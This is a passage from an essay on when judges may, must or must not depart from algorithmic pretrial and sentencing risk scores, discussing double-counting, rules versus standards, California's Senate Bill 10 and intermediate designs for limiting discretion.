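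A similar problem arose with the PSA's violence flag in Cook County, which includes Chicago. According to The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray*, fewer than 1 per cent of flagged defendants were charged with a new violent crime while released, less than a tenth of the rate in the training documents. If the cut-off for violence were 5 per cent, a judge who relied on the documents would jail these defendants, while one who relied on the court data would release them. The court data probably understate the risk somewhat, because judges may have jailed the most dangerous flagged defendants. Nor could a Cook County judge rely on New Jersey's much higher rate for the same flag.

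### Facts the score has already counted

A judge who cites a fact that the tool has already counted uses the same evidence twice. Suppose people who would commit misconduct are twice as likely as others to have missed court before, and the tool has used this to estimate a defendant's risk at 30 per cent. If the judge doubles the odds again because of the missed date, she gets 46 per cent and jails him, although his risk is still 30 per cent.

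The points may still leave out a relevant fact. The PSA assigns the same points for missing court whether the defendant overslept or fled to another state under a false name. A judge may rely on the flight if she states that she is doing so.

### Aims other than risk

At sentencing, a fact can make an offender both more likely to reoffend and less to blame. Youth is the clearest example. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, report that age alone explains almost 60 per cent of the variation in COMPAS scores. They argue that a judge who sees only the score may not realise this, and may give an offender a longer sentence for being young, which the law normally treats as a reason for mercy. But judges in Virginia tended to be lenient towards young offenders, against the tool's recommendations.

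To weigh the two effects, a judge has to know how much of the score comes from age. The weights in the PSA, which is not a sentencing tool, show how large that share can be. Being 22 or younger adds two points to the new-arrest total, as many as three or more violent convictions add. If a sentencing tool had similar weights and gave a 20-year-old seven points, the judge could see that he would have had five at 30. She might then decide that his youth should not count against him at all, or that it should count a little because the public needs protection. Either decision is defensible, and no data on reoffending could show which is right.

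Before trial, a judge has no power to punish, so the defendant's youth cannot be a reason for a lighter punishment. But jail can still do more harm in one case than in another. Suppose a defendant is the only carer of two small children, and the judge thinks that jailing him needlessly would be twice as bad as usual. This doubles *C* and leaves *L* unchanged, so the cut-off rises from 40 to 57 per cent. If the tool estimates his risk at 50 per cent and she accepts that estimate, she should still release him, even though the framework recommends detention.

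A judge's belief that 40 per cent is too high a cut-off for everybody does not justify a departure in a single case. The objection applies equally to every defendant with the same score, so it is not a reason to make an exception for one of them. The judge should raise it with the officials who wrote the framework.

### Permitted, required or barred

If only the arithmetic mattered, a judge would have to depart from the recommendation whenever the revised risk was on the other side of the cut-off, and could not depart otherwise. But the revised risk usually depends on a ratio that the judge has guessed and nobody else can check. It would be strange for the law to compel her to act on a guess, or for an appeal court to overturn her decision because the court guessed differently. A duty to depart makes more sense when someone else can check the reason against documents. The following division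 seems reasonable.

| Ground | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact outside the tool | A one-way ticket for the day before trial | Permits a departure, and requires one if the fact is verified and plainly outweighs the score |
| Wrong input | A missed date that belongs to the defendant's brother | Requires a corrected score |
| Known fault in the tool | OxRec's swapped formulas | Requires a corrected score, or a decision without one |
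| Person unlike those the tool was built on | A first-time suspect scored by a tool for prisoners | Permits less weight for the score |
| Outdated tool | Recent local figures far below the prediction | Permits an adjustment, which should be the same for everyone affected |
| Fact already counted | "He missed court last year" | Barred, unless the judge identifies something that the points leave out |
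| Lower blame because of youth | A 19-year-old burglar at sentencing | Permits leniency |
| Unusual cost of jail | The only carer of small children | Permits leniency |
| Punishment before trial | "He should not be home tomorrow" | Barred |

A judge who must correct a score will not necessarily reach a different result, because the new score may lead to the same recommendation. A departure can also be lawful even if one of the reasons for it is barred. A judge who cites both the old missed date and the one-way ticket can still rely on the ticket. She should say that the ticket would have been enough on its own. Otherwise, an appeal court may have to send the case back because it cannot tell which reason decided it, as happened to Jonathan Mercedes.

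## Arguments for and against fixing the limit by rule

A statute could list the grounds on which a judge may, must or must not depart from an algorithm's recommendation. It could instead allow departures for good reason, without listing the grounds, and leave appeal courts to decide what counts as a good reason. Lawyers call this a choice between a rule and a standard, and their debate over it long predates the use of risk scores in court.

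### Rules and standards

Shiffrin (2010) uses "rule" to mean a directive that requires a decision-maker to respond "in a determinate way to the presence of delimited triggering facts". A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules and Standards* (Schlag 1985) divides legal commands into a trigger and a response, either of which can be hard (fixed by law) or soft (left to judgement). Laws on departures include all four combinations.

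| Trigger | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | California's Senate Bill 10: if the assessment is "high risk", the judge may not release the person before his first hearing |
| Hard | Soft | The same bill: if a prosecutor asks for detention, the judge must give the assessment "significant weight" |
| Soft | Hard | Kentucky, 2011: if the judge finds that a defendant is low risk, she must release him without money bail |
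| Soft | Soft | England: if following the guidelines would be contrary to the interests of justice, the judge may choose another sentence |

Schlag thought that nobody can settle the dispute between rules and standards in general, because the arguments for each come in matching pairs. For example, a rule is more predictable than a standard but less flexible. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, made the question more tractable by comparing their costs. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule costs more to create, because somebody has to investigate the question and settle it in advance, but less to apply, because lawyers and judges don't have to work out the answer each time. A rule therefore tends to be cheaper when the same question comes up often.

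A rule saves time overall only if the situation it covers arises often enough. Suppose officials need 300 hours to write a rule about court dates that a defendant missed because he was in custody elsewhere, and the rule saves ten minutes of argument each time it applies. It would have to apply in 1,800 cases to save the hours spent writing it. New Jersey judges held about 14,000 detention hearings in 2017, so if the question arose in one hearing in twenty, reaching 1,800 cases would take about two and a half years. A rule about defendants who buy a one-way ticket for the day before their trial would need 900 years if it took as long to write, saved as much time per case, and applied to only two defendants a year.

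The calculation leaves out wrong decisions, which matter more than lawyers' time. People often object that rules are too crude to avoid such mistakes. Kaplow, however, separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule can be more elaborate than a standard. A crude rule may therefore need more detail rather than more discretion, though every added detail gives a judge something else to establish and lawyers something else to dispute.

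### Arguments for a rule

One argument for a rule is that courts should treat like cases alike, and under a loose standard the result depends too much on who hears the case. In Harris County, two magistrates agreed on similar cases much less often than one magistrate agreed with herself. Manchanda and colleagues also set aside the decisions that no simple decision tree could reproduce, and found that trees at most five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Most of the magistrates were already following something like a rule, but each had her own unwritten version that defendants could not read.

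A defender of discretion can answer that a rule treats people alike when they match on the factors it considers, even if they differ in other ways that matter. Two men may have the same score although one has told his family that he is leaving the state, and treating them the same would be unfair. This is a good reason not to bind judges to the score alone, but it does not excuse magistrates' disagreement about the significance of a defendant being 24.

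The argument from error is more direct:

1. The law should restrict a power that people mostly use badly.
2. Where researchers could check, most judges' departures led to more misconduct than following the tool would have.
3. The law should therefore restrict departures.

The second premise rests mainly on the mid-Atlantic study, and the Dane County trial is evidence against it, at least for the cut-offs that officials chose there. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, also object to researchers' use of arrests to measure accuracy, because arrests depend on policing. Suppose two groups of 100 men each include 20 who commit a crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The records will show 10 offenders in the first group and 5 in the second. A tool trained on these records will rate the first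 group as twice as dangerous, and a judge who correctly treats the groups alike will look less accurate than the tool.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analysed the public COMPAS data and found that it contained racial bias and that standard models made the bias worse. The bias is a weaker objection when the algorithm predicts missed court dates, which courts record themselves. Their analysis also does not show that judges correct the bias. In New York City, judges rejected recommendations for release more often when the defendant was Black.

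In *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, Ryberg (2024) objects to judging a method by its accuracy at all. He compares risk tools with Covid tests. A false positive keeps a healthy person at home for a few days, while a false negative lets an infected person spread the disease, so a less accurate test can be better if it makes fewer of the serious errors. Suppose one method of predicting reoffending makes 20 errors in 100 cases, 15 of them needless imprisonment and 5 missed reoffenders. Another makes 25 errors, 5 of them needless imprisonment and 20 missed reoffenders. If needless imprisonment is twice as bad as a missed reoffender and counts double, the weighted total is 35 for the more accurate method and 30 for the other.

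This is a strong objection to binding judges to a tool's cut-off, but it does not undermine the mid-Atlantic result, because that study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If both release 800 of 1,000 people, then for every additional person the judge releases who commits misconduct, the judge also jails one more person who would not have. Both kinds of error rise together, so the comparison does not depend on which kind is worse.

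Supporters of a rule also point out that when people know the limit, a defence lawyer can prepare to show that a departure exceeds it, and an auditor can count how often judges exceed it. Garrett and Monahan complain that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, has no detailed regulations on what a risk assessment should contain, how experts should review it, or what standard appeal courts should apply.

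An audit of this kind can show only that judges obeyed the rule. Dutch courts could have followed OxRec perfectly for years without anyone noticing that its formulas were swapped. Shiffrin adds that a vague standard can be good because it makes people think about what is right. She has citizens in mind, but the point seems to apply to judges too. A judge has to think about the defendant to decide whether monthly meetings are enough to protect a witness, but not to check whether his score is above 5. However, Kentucky's judges faced a vague question, and many answered it with the words "flight risk". Vagueness probably does little good unless someone also requires judges to explain their reasoning.

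### Arguments against a rule

Lawmakers who write a rule in advance cannot foresee every fact that should change the result, so a judge without discretion will eventually have to order something that everyone in the courtroom can see is wrong. Manchanda and colleagues think that much of judging already resembles an algorithm, but they still consider it essential that a person can correct such cases. They note that errors in criminal records should be rare but are not.

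Whether a binding rule works better than discretion depends on how many unforeseen cases the rule gets wrong and how many mistakes judges make when they look for such cases. Suppose the rule gives an obviously wrong result in 20 of 1,000 cases. Judges with discretion correct 15 of these but also make 40 mistaken departures in other cases, so discretion produces 45 errors to the rule's 20. If judges made only 10 mistaken departures, discretion would produce 15 errors and would be better. A legislature cannot determine which of these describes its courts from a general argument about unforeseen cases.

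A limit can also become outdated, because officials fit it to one tool and one population, and then the tool changes or crime falls. The usual answer is to review the limit at fixed intervals, but a binding limit prevents officials from collecting some of the evidence a review would need. Researchers can estimate how high-scoring defendants would behave on release because some judges release them. If the law forbids every judge to do so, nobody can learn from new cases that the cut-off has become too strict. A legislature could avoid this by exempting a random sample of cases near the cut-off, though it would have to defend deliberately treating similar people differently.

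### Who sets the cut-offs: Senate Bill 10

A binding limit also gives power to whoever decides where "high risk" begins. California nearly tested this with Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law that would have replaced money bail with decisions about risk. The lawyer Hiltachk (2018) reproduced the law's full text in *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum*, his request that the state prepare a popular vote on it.

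Under the law, officials called Pretrial Assessment Services would have assessed most people in custody with a risk tool. They would have released low-risk people without asking a judge, apart from those with certain charges or records. If they assessed someone as high risk, neither they nor a judge could release that person before arraignment, the first court hearing. At arraignment, the judge had to release the defendant unless the prosecutor asked for detention. If the prosecutor did, the judge had to give "significant weight" to the officials' assessment when deciding whether to hold the defendant until the detention hearing. For someone in custody, that hearing had to take place within three court days.

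At the detention hearing, the recommendation was only one of eight listed considerations. A high-risk assessment created a presumption of detention only when combined with another fact, such as a recent conviction for a serious felony or a threat to a witness. The judge could not order detention without clear and convincing evidence. The tool therefore had the most authority in the first hours after an arrest and less as the case went on. This decline makes some sense because a judge has the least private information at the beginning, but a person can lose a job in those first few days.

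The law defined high risk only as a "significant" level of risk, medium as "moderate" and low as "minimal". A panel of four experts and three judicial officers, chosen by the Chief Justice, had to decide which scores matched these words. If a California court had used the PSA, the invented defendant's two scores of 4 could have counted as medium or high. Either way, his pending charge would have stopped the officials from releasing him. If that charge was a misdemeanour and the panel called his scores medium, a judge could have released him before arraignment. If the panel called them high, the judge would have had no power to release him at that stage.

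*The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) uses Senate Bill 10 to argue that the debate over whether tools are fair neglects how statutes divide power over them. The bill let each local court choose a tool from a state list but had the state panel set the cut-offs. A local court that found the cut-off was sending too many residents to jail could change the tool but not the cut-off. The division also makes it hard to know whom to blame for a bad result.

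EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the law handed crucial decisions about freedom to the companies that make the tools. *Privatizing Sentencing* makes a similar complaint about sentencing laws, arguing that they let private actors use government power with little public oversight. In California, a company's formula would have ranked people, but a public panel, though not one elected for that purpose, would have set the cutoff for jail.

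The best answer to these objections is that somebody always sets a cut-off. Without a panel, each judge sets her own and does not publish it. The legislature could also have made the choice itself by defining high risk as, say, a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest, and voters could then have held its members responsible for the figure. But this would work only with a calibrated tool.

Senate Bill 10 never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020 (Los Angeles Times, *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected*, 2020). GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020) gives the final count as 56.4 to 43.6 per cent. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* reports that law enforcement groups generally opposed the law too, while many progressive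 groups wanted to end cash bail but feared that the new system would jail more people. The result should therefore not be read as a verdict on algorithms.

### Whether a bound judge still judges the individual

The most fundamental objection is that a defendant is entitled to a judgment on his own case, which a judge who must follow a tool cannot give him. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, connects this to an old dispute between legal formalists and legal realists. Formalists hold that laws have a fixed meaning, which judges apply to the facts to reach the one correct result. Realists call this "mechanical jurisprudence" and reply that decisions always depend on things outside the text, such as the public good. Pruss argues that people who use risk tools to remove discretion take the formalist side without admitting it. A tool always gives the same recommendation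 for the same facts, and it cannot reinterpret a principle when circumstances change.

The charge fits a binding recommendation better than an advisory score, because a judge can read that a man has a 20 per cent risk without accepting any theory of law. Pruss grants that the effect depends on how much the score influences the judge, and the Pennsylvania judges she later interviewed hardly used their risk-assessment tool.

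Formalists can reply, as Pruss explains, that even if judges do not decide strictly by rules, they should, because otherwise it is hard to tell a judgment from a personal opinion. She illustrates this worry with an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave American federal judges invented cases, varying whether the precedents for the defendant were strong or weak and whether the defendant was likeable. The defendant's character predicted the rulings better than the precedents did, although the judges' written reasons mentioned only the law. Pruss adopts a middle position from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that legal principles constrain judges but that judges must still interpret them.

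Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry more about the long-term risk that lawmakers will start to rewrite the law in terms a machine can measure. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, which favours standard treatment and which AI makes look efficient and impartial. In their example, a legislature replaces the idea that a murderer must have a "malignant heart" with something easier to compute. Kentucky's 2026 bill would take a small step in this direction by replacing the judge's finding of low risk with the tool's category.

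For sentencing, Ryberg doubts that anyone can yet tell when an algorithm is good enough to replace a judge. Judges give different sentences for the same crime, so it is unclear whose sentences the algorithm should match. A better test would need a theory of how severely each crime should be punished, and philosophers have not worked one out in enough detail. He thinks the lack of such a theory also affects tools that only advise. This is a serious problem for binding judges to a recommended sentence, but it does not favour discretion either, since nobody can show that the judge's own sentence was right. The problem is smaller before trial, where the judge has fewer aims to balance.

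Opponents of binding rules also often appeal to judicial independence, which means that a judge decides on the law and the facts without instructions or pressure from the government, her superiors or the parties. She is still bound by the law, so a general statute that tells her when she may depart from the algorithm does not necessarily threaten her independence. The risk is greater when someone outside the court can change results without changing the law, for example by adjusting a formula, or when a judge's career depends on how she decides.

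### Four intermediate designs

As a middle option between a binding rule and complete discretion, a legislature could let a judge be more lenient than the recommendation for any honest reason but require solid proof before she is stricter. Kentucky's default was a mild version of this. It required a judge to give a reason for money bail but not for release, and Albright found that release without money bail rose. In felony cases, New York City's judges rejected lenient advice far more often than strict advice, so the limit would apply where they depart most. The limit would also preserve evidence about how defendants behave on release.

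A rule that lets judges depart from the algorithm more freely towards release than towards detention can lead to mistaken releases. It also does nothing for a defendant whom the algorithm recommends detaining, since a judge who agrees can follow the recommendation. The rule would stop judges from overriding a recommendation of release on a hunch, but this is a modest threat to their independence, since the law commonly makes the prosecutor prove the need for detention anyway.

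A limit could instead vary with a judge's record, so that those who improve on the tool may depart more freely. Judges do differ in skill, but measuring it takes a very long time. In the mid-Atlantic study, an average judge released about 500 people in three and a half years, and about 15 per cent of released defendants committed misconduct. To estimate one judge's rate with a standard error of one percentage point, a court would need about 1,275 releases:

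√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,275) ≈ 0.01

At that pace, she would need nearly nine years to show convincingly that she was two points better than the tool, even if the court knew the tool's own rate exactly. Many judges would have moved to other work by then.

This design threatens judicial independence more than the other three. A judge who will lose some of her powers if a released man offends has a personal stake in keeping him in jail. Somebody would also have to grade the judges, and the Chinese alerts show how easily statistical comparison turns into supervision by superiors. Two defendants with the same facts would have different chances of a departure because of their judges' past cases. Showing each judge her own results privately would be safer. Manchanda and colleagues suggest using the patterns they found for training and guidelines, which could be done without changing judges' powers.

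There is more evidence on a closed list of grounds, and most of it is discouraging. The federal Sentencing Commission deleted most of its list, though *Booker* had already made the list easy for judges to avoid. Judging by the hearing records from Harris County, a list could fairly easily include mistakes on a form and events in another county. The details of an offence are harder to list, because an entry broad enough to cover them would permit departure for nearly any reason.

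Judges might also simply copy phrases from the list, the way the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment cited precedents. A list of forbidden grounds leaves a judge more independence than a list of permitted ones. She can obey a ban on citing race, or on counting the same missed court date twice, and still respond to a fact that nobody foresaw. If the law lists the only permitted grounds, she has to ignore such a fact or disguise it as something on the list.

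Finally, a court could have the judge record her own view before she sees the score. This might reduce automation bias, because a judge who has already written "release" may be less likely to defer to the score. There is little direct evidence that this works in court, and the Dane County and Utah trials did not test it. In both trials, seeing the PSA made judges only slightly more likely to agree with its advice, so there may not be much deference to prevent in such courts. A judge may also defend her first view against a score that should have changed her mind. Writing even a short note takes time, and Esthappan reports that pretrial hearings last only two to five minutes.

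The procedure leaves the judge free to decide as she likes, so it threatens her independence less than the other designs do. But if she writes "release", sees a high score and then orders detention, the record gives the defendant better evidence that the score decided his case than Loomis had. Judges who know this may write something vague, or stick to their first view to avoid trouble. A court could seal the notes and use them only for research, but then the defendant could not use them in his appeal.
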